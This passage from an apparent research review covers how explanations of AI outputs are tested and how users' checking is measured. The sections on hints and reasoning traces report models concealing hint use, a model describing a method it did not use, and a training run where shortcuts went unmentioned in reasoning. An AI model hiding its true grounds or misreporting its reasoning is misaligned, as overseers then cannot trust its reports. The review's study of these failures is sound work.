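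Changing the order of the items may allow a better compromise. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* suggests placing sources above the explanation, because people seem somewhat less inclined to open a source after reading a good explanation. Nobody in that experiment saw the sources first, so this is a guess. Pilot sessions by Warren and colleagues offer some support. When people had the passages at hand and no time limit, they often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the model's verdict and explanation. The researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the model, but a designer who wants users to check answers might prefer that they focus on the evidence.

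Evidence should also appear in the same window as the answer, with the name of its source. The name lets users judge the quality of the source. Without it, they may rely on cues such as the number of statistics. Users who suspect that the model has quoted a passage out of context still need a link to the full document.

Longer excerpts take more time to read but are more likely to include all the necessary evidence. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given ten passages, averaging 188 words each, spent two and a half minutes on a claim. People given ChatGPT's explanation spent one minute and were about equally accurate overall. Showing only the sentence that settles the question, as in the earlier example of Einstein's birthplace, would save most of that time. But the software has to find the right sentence, and even the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5%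 of the claims. A user who sees only one sentence cannot tell what is missing, so the surrounding text should be one click away.

Shortening a trace can remove details that expose an error. When Zhu and colleagues simplified models' justifications for school arithmetic answers, their AI judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges' scores fell by 0.06 to 0.08 for all three models tested, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Numbered steps and more formal wording also lowered the scores, though by less. Pointing out where the model's other attempts at the problem disagreed raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.08. Adding a few lines of new information is therefore more useful than tidying the same reasoning.

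Mishra and colleagues propose that systems made of several parts show the parts' separate results only when they conflict, and explain the conflict, such as why the photographs and the mileage suggest different prices. This would remove the display of agreement that made people accept more errors. Regular users might still learn that the parts agree when no conflict is shown, and take that as confirmation.

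## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Fok and Weld argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness when someone has to judge an isolated decision, because a path through a maze is easy to check even if the model guessed the exit before drawing it. They cite psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of how people often reach an answer by quick intuition and then justify it with slower reasoning. A listener who can follow that reasoning can check whether the answer is right, even though the reasoning does not describe how the person found it.

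The argument fails when nobody can check the answer. Someone refused a loan will never find out whether she would have repaid it, so she can only examine the reasons for the refusal. If the lender's explanation lists her late payments but the decision depended mostly on her part-time hours, she will dispute the wrong thing. An explanation of a discriminatory decision also has to be faithful, because the discrimination lies in how the model reached the decision. Fok and Weld would probably accept both cases. They limit their claim to explanations used to help people decide correctly, and grant that explanations may be better suited to other purposes, such as audits and legal compliance.

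Faithfulness can also affect whether a user should believe an answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who suggests an answer and finds that the model agrees. The agreement is independent evidence only if the model would have given that answer anyway. Suppose the user is 60% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the model is right on 80% of such questions. Independent agreement should raise the user's confidence to (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 86%, provided that the user and the model tend to make different mistakes. If the model only followed the suggestion, the user's confidence should stay at 60%. A user who can't look up the answer therefore needs a true account of what the model relied on.

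To test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, researchers change something the explanation should reflect and see whether it changes too. Most of these tests cover many cases, so they show how far to trust a method, not whether any one explanation is faithful.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps of images. They made a heat map with a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made a new map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its heat map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't be describing anything the trained network had learned.

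In a second version, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of these images but could only guess on new ones. A heat map that explains how a network links images to labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, and GradCAM, which works from one of the network's later layers. Two others, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation because people expect the network to rely on the pixels that show the bird.

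With a popular method called Integrated Gradients, the shape of the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, soon bore no relation to the original ones. The shape remained because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and a reference image, which is often plain black. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed that the explanation had become meaningless.

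*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on pictures with two objects, where it highlighted the one that determined the label. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, a faithful map and an outline of the bird may look similar, so the original test may have been unfair to some methods. Passing also proves little, since a wrong map can still depend on the model's weights. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) applies a version of it to 100 images alongside other measures.

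### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test an explanation more directly if they know what it ought to show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, arranged this by training models to cheat. One of their tasks was to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and the test went like this:

1. Paste a hospital tag onto all the training X-rays of children who have not reached puberty, then train a model on the altered data.
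2. Add the tag to X-rays that the model puts in other age groups. If more than 85% of them switch to "pre-puberty", the model relies on the tag.
3. Make heat maps for tagged X-rays and compare them with the ideal map, which marks only the tag.
4. Repeat the comparison with a model that ignores the tag, to see whether the maps raise false alarms.

Four heat map methods mostly found the hospital tag when the model relied on it. Their maps' similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. But when the model ignored the tag, the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61. A radiologist who sees a heat map light up over a hospital tag therefore has some reason to suspect that the model used it, but not enough to conclude that it did. The methods also did poorly at revealing a model's reliance on a blurred background, even when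 the researchers knew to look for it.

The same study asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model themselves. The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median rating in each condition.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
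|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People with heat maps rated the cheating model a point below the sound one, with or without the warning, but still put it in the middle of the scale. The test of named concepts, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, did no better without the warning, but with it was the only aid that led people to reject the cheating model. The participants were judging a whole model, and someone with a single heat map would have had even less evidence.

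*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and its conclusions are more optimistic that some of them can. Neither study solves the problem that a user has to recognise a shortcut when an explanation shows it. A slight difference in how two hospitals' scanners render bone is harder to recognise than a hospital tag.

### Deleting the features that matter

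If an explanation correctly identifies the features behind an output, removing them should change the output a lot. In the deletion test, software removes features in the order the explanation ranks them and records how the model's output changes. In the insertion test, it starts from an empty input and adds the features back in the same order. In both tests, the output should change faster with a faithful ranking than with a random one.

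The comparison with a random order is essential. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) includes it in tests on maps of defects in silicon wafers. The deletion score is the model's average output as pixels are removed, so a lower score is better. Heat maps for one network, DenseNet121, scored 0.544, worse than the 0.508 for removing pixels at random. For a small vision transformer, a method based on the network's attention scored 0.221, against 0.480 for random removal. A user who saw only the two heat maps could not have known that one was worse than random. Attributions can also pass on data other than images, as in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), where they clearly beat random order on both tests across 30 series of sales data.

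Removing a feature means putting something else in its place, and the choice can decide the result. The lender's formula from the section on counterfactuals shows why:

score = 0.08 × income − 0.1 × debt − 2

The applicant has an income of €40,000 and debts of €20,000. Setting her income to zero lowers her score by 3.2, and setting her debts to zero raises it by 2, so income seems to matter more. But if the tester instead moves each figure up or down by €1,000, income changes the score by 0.08 and debt changes it by 0.1, so debt seems to matter more. If the tester replaces her figures with those of an average applicant, who has an income of €42,000 and debts of €10,000, income changes the score by only 0.16 and debt by 1. All three results are correct, but an explanation that ranks income first passes only the first test.

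Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that this happens even with linear models like the lender's. They also scored more than 15 heat map methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed with what they used to replace deleted pixels, such as black, noise or blur. A developer could therefore make a favoured method look best by choosing the replacement.

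Deletion also produces strange inputs. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may change because the picture is odd rather than because the important part is gone. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image reasonably natural. One remedy is to train the model on altered inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its weights predict how the output changes when the input is changed, and if the model's training included inputs changed in that way. This is a clear standard, but most models in use were not trained to meet it.

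### Comparing explanations of the same case

A user who can't run these tests might check whether a second explanation method agrees with the first. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always did this, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy supported the model's prediction according to one explanation but weighed against it according to another.

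Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, with a correlation of 0.90. But the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of several noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001. The researchers also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary reason, such as favouring a particular method, or did not know.

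Two methods can disagree and both be correct if they answer different questions, as in the lender's formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between methods to hidden choices, such as which reference case a method compares the input with. It proposes that anyone who reports an attribution should also report these choices. A loan officer could then at least find out whether "income: +3.2" means compared with no income or compared with the average applicant. Agreement does not prove that an explanation is correct, because two methods that share a flaw will agree.

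Some differences between explanations are only noise. LIME works from random samples, so two runs on the same case can give different weights. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how the explanations of 120 cases change when numbers such as income are grouped into a few broad bands. With three bands, about 5% of SHAP's total weight typically moved between features, enough to reorder those in the middle of the ranking, often with no real change in the prediction. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. The features at the top of the ranking stayed the same throughout. Users should therefore run a method twice on the same case before interpreting a difference, and ignore the order of features in the middle of the ranking.

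Another way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model so simple that its true weights are available. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did this for a model of heart disease risk. With 500 samples, a version of SHAP ranked the features almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. LIME levelled off at about 0.63 however many samples it used, and found only about six of the ten most important features. These figures are for the model as a whole, so explanations of single cases could be better or worse.

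### What a feature's weight cannot reveal

Even an attribution that works as designed may not answer the user's question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both guarantee that the weights they assign to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, such as the average. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and an applicant scores 2 points above average. Income must then have a weight of +2, whether her score would rise, fall or stay the same if she earned a little more, so she can't tell from the weight whether a raise would help.

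In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem persists with many features. Their theorem covers every method in which the weights add up as described and, where features do not interact, each weight depends only on its own feature. For any weight such a method might give a feature, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, some model has both. A user who knows only the weight therefore can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether small changes to the feature would have any effect.

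The theorem describes the worst case for flexible models such as neural networks, and it does not apply to linear models. Networks trained in practice might not reach that worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the case in question. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

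One recommended test is to query the model directly. Suppose a loan officer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the feature does, the proposed formula gives *n* random queries a probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ of revealing such an effect, which is 92% after five queries, with no false positives. Testing ten features in combination takes about 20,000 queries to reach 90%. Software can run these queries quickly, but applicants can't run them without access to the model.

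Related features cause another problem. If high earners also tend to have large savings, a model based mainly on income and one based mainly on savings may predict defaults equally well. Explanations that are true to these models will rank the two features in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in such cases no method can rank all the features, stay faithful to each model, and give the same ranking for every equally good model. An applicant refused both before and after the lender retrained its model could therefore receive two different reasons, and both could be true.

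Researchers continue to use and refine feature attribution despite these problems. For checking a single decision, an attribution is best treated as a list of features to test. If it lists part-time work as the main reason for refusing a loan application, the loan officer can change that field, rerun the application and see whether the model still refuses it.

### Hints and reasoning traces

A language model's written reasoning is also an explanation, and researchers test it by giving the model a hint. They ask a question several times to learn the model's usual answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different one. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The score is the share of these cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

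The method comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). In one version, the researchers put several worked examples before the question and ordered the options in each example so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then chose "(A)" more often, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other justifications.

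Models trained to reason at length explain themselves more faithfully, but not faithfully enough to rely on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models more faithful, but not fully. One way to detect unfaithful reasoning without a hint is to ask two questions that should have opposite answers and check whether the model argues for the same answer to both.

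Other tests change the reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after researchers corrupt a step, the model probably did not depend on that step. A user can't use such a trace as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

A test that counts only the hints a model mentions would give a perfect score to a model that always claimed to have used the hint. Zhou and colleagues therefore also counted false claims. They gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end each reply with a line naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as having influenced the model if the model gave the suggested answer at most once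 in those four tries, and as having had no influence if it gave that answer three or four times.

Nine of the eleven models acknowledged influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. The other two did so more often, but also gave credit to suggestions that had made no difference:

| Model | Named the suggestion when it had changed the answer | Named it when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
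| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

Suppose suggestions change 30% of GPT-5.5's answers. When the model names the suggestion as a reason, the chance that the suggestion changed the answer is (0.3 × 0.55) / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.23), or about 51%. When the model does not name it, the chance is still 20%. The model's stated reasons give a user some information, but the user would learn far more by asking the question again in a new chat without the suggestion.

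Training can improve these reports. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on the models' own answers, after correcting each closing line to match what had happened when they removed the suggestion. One of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49% to 86% on the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, where guessing scores 50%. When trained instead to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, the model reached 74% in the reasoning but stayed at 50% in the final answer, so a user who did not open the trace would have gained nothing. Training on users' suggestions alone also made the model worse at reporting other influences, such as a retrieved document.

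Training can also make traces less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relies on a trace to check the grounds for an answer needs to know whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, and needs test results for the version in use.

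### Reading the model's internals

Hints, planted shortcuts and reruns all require someone to guess a cause and then test it. A model's internal activity might reveal a cause that nobody thought of. Three kinds of tool are designed to find such causes in the activity behind a single answer.

Attribution graphs are the most detailed kind of explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a substitute built from features that people can interpret more easily. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed some of those features in the real model to see whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

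One graph shows how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The answer was right and carrying the 1 is a valid way to check it, but the model had not used that method. The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Specialists interpreted the graphs, and the study did not test whether a user could judge an answer better with one.

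A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that takes in a model's internal activity and predicts something about the output, such as whether the answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found that the models' internal activity contained information about whether an answer was right, especially at the words that stated the answer. But a probe trained on one kind of question often failed on others, so a hospital would need to train and test a probe on its own kind of question before showing the result to a physician. The physician would then see a reliability score, which has the same strengths and limits as any other reliability score and doesn't explain why the model gave its answer. The researchers did not test these probes with users either.

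The third kind of tool describes a model's internal activity in words. Many of these tools start with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model then writes a label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it. A user might see that features labelled "late payments" and "female applicant" were active when the model refused a loan.

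Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this approach with a method much like the randomisation test for heat maps. They fixed key parts of an autoencoder at or near random values, trained the rest, and compared it with a fully trained autoencoder, mainly on the small open model Gemma-2-2B. The labels predicted when features would be active almost as well for the partly random version (0.87) as for the fully trained one (0.90). The two versions were also about equally good for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 and 0.72).

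This shows that a convincing label and a good score are not enough to establish that a feature is part of how the model works, though it does not prove that the features of trained autoencoders are meaningless. In a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features in the more realistic of two settings, although they reproduced most of the activity. They mostly found the common features, so they would tend to miss an unusual reason for an unusual decision.

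An active feature may also have had no effect on the answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to estimate how much each of 116 active features mattered, then altered the features to measure their real effects. The estimates correlated weakly with the size of the effects (about 0.26 to 0.28) and did not reliably predict their direction. A user could see that "late payments" mattered but not whether it counted for or against the applicant.

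Tools that write whole sentences about a model's activity have not done better so far. The descriptions that Karvonen and colleagues tested almost never stated the true cause of an answer, and another language model, not a person, read them. A lay user would presumably find them no easier to use, and would need the developer to run the tool, since *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* lists access to the weights among the barriers. A description could still be useful if it suggested a cause that a user could test. For example, if it mentioned the applicant's postcode, the lender could change the postcode and run the application again.

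## Measuring whether users' checks are accurate

An explanation can accurately describe the model and still leave users accepting wrong answers, so anyone who builds a tool for checking decisions has to test it on people. Many of the experiments described so far measured related things, such as whether people agreed with the model, could predict it, or felt they understood it, rather than whether they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The study of the heartbeat interface, for example, recorded how often physicians agreed with the model's labels but not how often the physicians were right. A hospital would need a different study to find out whether the interface helps its staff judge individual labels.

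### How to run the study

1. Collect real heartbeats whose correct labels come from a source other than the model, such as cardiologists who had the whole recording.
2. Run the model on them, and choose cases so that it is wrong on a fixed share, the same for every group.
3. Assign physicians to groups at random. One group works without the model, one sees its label with a calibrated confidence score, and one sees the label, the score and the interface.
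4. In the two groups that get help, ask for the physician's own label first. Then show the help and ask again.
5. Compare the final labels with the correct ones, separately for beats the model got right and beats it got wrong. Do the same for the group without the model, although its members never saw the model's labels.
6. Record how long each judgement takes.

Suitable cases are hard to find. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, reviewed more than forty collections of test questions, looking for realistic tasks where at least 90% of the reference answers were correct and a trial model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a collection because models did too well on it. The model scored about 96% on two collections, which leaves about four errors in every hundred cases for people to catch.

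Researchers disagree about whether to ask users for their own answer before showing them the model's advice. The first answer lets researchers see what the advice changed. Without it, they can't tell whether a physician who agrees with the model would have chosen the same label anyway. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one measure that requires a first answer, the share of initially wrong answers that people switch to match correct advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer first at least once.

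Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to show the advice at once. They point out that many people at work never make their own decision before seeing the model's, and that a first answer can anchor the second. If the hospital has the resources, it should add a group that sees the label from the start, as its physicians would on the ward. It can then use the answers from the group without the model to estimate what these physicians would have answered on their own.

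### Two rates instead of one

Step 5 yields two numbers. Let *q*₁ be the users' accuracy on cases the model got right, and *q*₀ their accuracy on cases it got wrong. The second is the error recovery rate that Cohen and colleagues reported for their puzzles. If the model is right on a share *p* of cases, then

users' accuracy = *p* × *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *q*₀

Suppose a developer tests two tools on 100 cases, of which the model gets 60 right. Users of the two tools do equally well overall, but the totals separate when the model's accuracy changes:

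| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model is right (*q*₁) | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong (*q*₀) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Right answers if the model gets 60 of 100 right | 54 + 12 = 66 | 46 + 20 = 66 |
| Right answers if the model gets 90 of 100 right | 81 + 3 = 84 | 69 + 5 = 74 |
| Right answers if the model gets 30 of 100 right | 27 + 21 = 48 | 23 + 35 = 58 |

Tool A is better for models that are right more than about 61% of the time, and tool B is better for models that are right less often. This assumes that the two rates stay the same, but they may change, because people who notice that a model is usually right may stop looking for its errors.

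With the 90% model, users of either tool do worse than someone who accepts every answer. Users beat that policy only if they correct more of the model's errors than they spoil of its right answers:

(1 − *p*) × *q*₀ > *p* × (1 − *q*₁)

This holds for tool A when the model is right less than 75% of the time, and for tool B when it is right less than about 68% of the time. So a developer who tests only on hard cases, where the model often fails, could report a benefit that turns into a loss in ordinary use.

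Schoeffer and colleagues use a hypothetical experiment to show that people can reach the same accuracy while relying on a model in very different ways. People answer yes-or-no questions with a model that is right 70% of the time. They accept half of its answers at random, so they are right 50% of the time. Two explanations each raise their accuracy to 60%, but with one, people accept only 30% of the answers, all of them right, while with the other they accept 90% and reject only right answers.

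The rates for the first explanation are *q*₁ = 0.43 and *q*₀ = 1, so people catch every error but reject more than half of the model's correct answers. For the second explanation, *q*₁ = 0.86 and *q*₀ = 0, so people catch no errors.

A reader can often recover the two rates from a study that reports only averages. For yes-or-no questions, the share of all cases in which people accepted a right answer is

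(model's accuracy + rate of agreement + final accuracy − 100%) ÷ 2

For the first explanation, this gives (70 + 30 + 60 − 100) ÷ 2 = 30%. Dividing that by the model's accuracy of 70% gives *q*₁. The other 30 points of final accuracy came from users rejecting wrong answers, and dividing them by the model's error rate of 30% gives *q*₀.

### A large study in which the average misleads

Shi and colleagues reported both rates for 3,957 questions like those people face when overseeing AI systems. Raters judged, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Three people answered each question unaided, three with one tool and three with another, and the most common answer in each trio counted as the committee's answer.

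The first tool showed three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence scores. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the others to the rater. The table splits each committee's accuracy by whether the model, answering alone, was right. The approximate figures follow from the accuracies and disagreement rates in the paper.

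| Committee | All questions | Model right (*q*₁) | Model wrong (*q*₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, split by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
| Unaided, split by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

With help from either model, committees correctly answered far fewer of the questions that model got wrong than unaided committees did. Sonnet got about 35 of every 100 questions wrong. Unaided committees answered 13 of those 35 correctly, and committees with Sonnet's help answered 7. This difference isn't visible in the first column, where Sonnet's help made almost no difference and Gemini's was slightly useful.

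The raters in the unaided rows saw no advice, yet they too did much worse on the questions the model got wrong, presumably because these were harder. The evidence of over-reliance is therefore the drop from the unaided rate, not a low *q*₀ by itself.

In one conversation, a chatbot chose a statement about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, which was the reference answer. Sonnet's list of candidate answers included "deceptive", but two of the three raters who saw the list chose "not deceptive". Across the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

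Some of the lost corrections would matter in practice. Committees correctly judged 89.7% of the robot's detailed unsafe plans when unaided, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Taking more time did not reliably help either. On a question about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, unaided raters took 27 to 80 seconds and all chose the right one, while raters with Gemini's smaller questions took 57 to 347 seconds and all chose the wrong one.

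These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or care. Each tool also used only one model, so the tool's effect can't be separated from the model's. On two sets of questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters, so their solo answers were not always the advice that raters saw.

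Still, *q*₀ fell sharply with both tools, and it fell for individual raters as well as committees. With the eight question sets weighted equally, individual raters' accuracy on the model's errors fell by 12.6 percentage points with Sonnet's help and 10.8 with Gemini's.

Some older ratings had no label for their condition, and the software counted them as unaided. These two mistakes nearly changed the result. On one set of factual questions, they produced about seven unaided ratings per question, compared with three for each tool. The extra ratings were enough to reverse the apparent effect of the tools, because a larger committee is usually more accurate. If each member is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and they err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three members and 87% with seven.

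On another set, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none of the answers given with Gemini's help, because that interface restricted what people could enter. Every group in a study should therefore answer in the same form, with the same number of people per case.

### Grading the user's strategy

The two rates measure users' reliance by how cases turned out. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the user accepts the model's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the user accepts an answer whenever the model can be expected to do better than the user would. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time is unsure of a case and accepts the answer of a model that is right 99.999% of the time. If that answer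 is wrong, the choice counts as over-reliance under outcome grading, even though it was sensible.

Outcome grading can also overlook differences in skill. In the earlier example, a model is right on 10% of images but always exposes its own errors. Two people use it, whom Fok and Weld call Avery and Blake. Both accept the model's answer exactly when it is right, so both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance. But Avery is better at classifying images alone, and ends up right on 82% of them, against 55% for Blake. Of the two rates, *q*₁ is 1 for both people, but they differ in *q*₀, which is 0.8 for Avery and 0.5 for Blake, because *q*₀ depends on whether users find the right answer and not just on whether they reject the wrong one.

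A sensible strategy for deciding which outputs to check can use more than the model's average accuracy. For example, a physician who knows that a program rarely raises false alarms might accept its alarms and examine the heartbeats it calls normal. Evaluating this strategy requires estimating how accurate the physician and the program are on each kind of case.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to measure the accuracy of users' checks. They imagine a perfectly rational person who sees the case, the user's answer and the model's answer, and has to pick one of the two answers. That person's expected score is the benchmark, the best the user and model could achieve together. The baseline is the expected score from always following the model or always following the user, whichever is higher.

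Suppose a physician and the heartbeat program agree on 60 of 100 beats and are both right on 50 of those. On each of the other 40, either the physician or the program is right, but not both. Twenty of these 40 beats have clean recordings, and the program is right on 15 of them. The other 20 have noisy recordings, and the physician is right on 15 of them.

| How the physician settles the 40 disagreements | Right out of 100 | Short of the benchmark |
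|---|---|---|
| Follows the program on the clean beats only | 80 | 0 |
| Follows it on the clean beats and half of the noisy ones | 75 | 5 |
| Follows it on half, chosen at random | 70 | 10 |
| Always follows it, or never does | 70 | 10 |

The physician who chooses at random follows the program as often as the ideal one, but on the wrong beats. Guo and colleagues call this failure to tell the cases apart discrimination loss. The physician who follows the program on half of the noisy beats tells the cases apart as well as anyone who follows it that often could. This physician loses five points by following it too often, which is reliance loss. A reminder to be more sceptical might help this second physician but would not help the first.

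Guo and colleagues applied this to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. People had relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. A tool for that task should therefore help users tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, since adjusting their overall level of trust would achieve much less.

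They also reanalysed the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews and found that even the ideal chooser would barely have improved on always following the AI. No explanation could have produced much complementary performance, so the experiment was a poor test of whether explanations can produce it. A developer can check for this problem in advance with a small pilot study that compares people's unaided answers with the model's answers to the same cases.

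The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with reviews or scans. The main analyses use an upper limit, calculated as if a person knew in hindsight who was right each time, so it overstates what anyone could achieve. Guo and colleagues also grouped similar cases to get a lower limit, and their conclusions held.

### Measures that can mislead

Testing people on the real task is slow and expensive, so researchers often use easier measures. A common one is simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's output from its explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this on new questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Their measure, precision, is the share of such expectations that match the model's answers.

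Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 80% precision on yes-or-no questions. In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because few people there eat pork, but then denied that it is hard to find pork belly there. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Readers therefore can't recognise a misleading explanation by how reasonable it seems, and developers can't use readers' approval in place of the test.

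Simulatability is useful evidence about why a model made a decision. If the stated reason for one loan refusal lets a loan officer predict other refusals, it probably describes something the model does. But the officer might predict every refusal of part-time workers and still not know which of those workers would have repaid. Chen and colleagues did not test whether higher precision helps people in any practical task.

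The result also depends on who makes the predictions and which questions the researcher asks. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one by about 15, because the stronger judge could already predict many answers without them. The types of question on which explanations helped most sometimes differed between the two judges.

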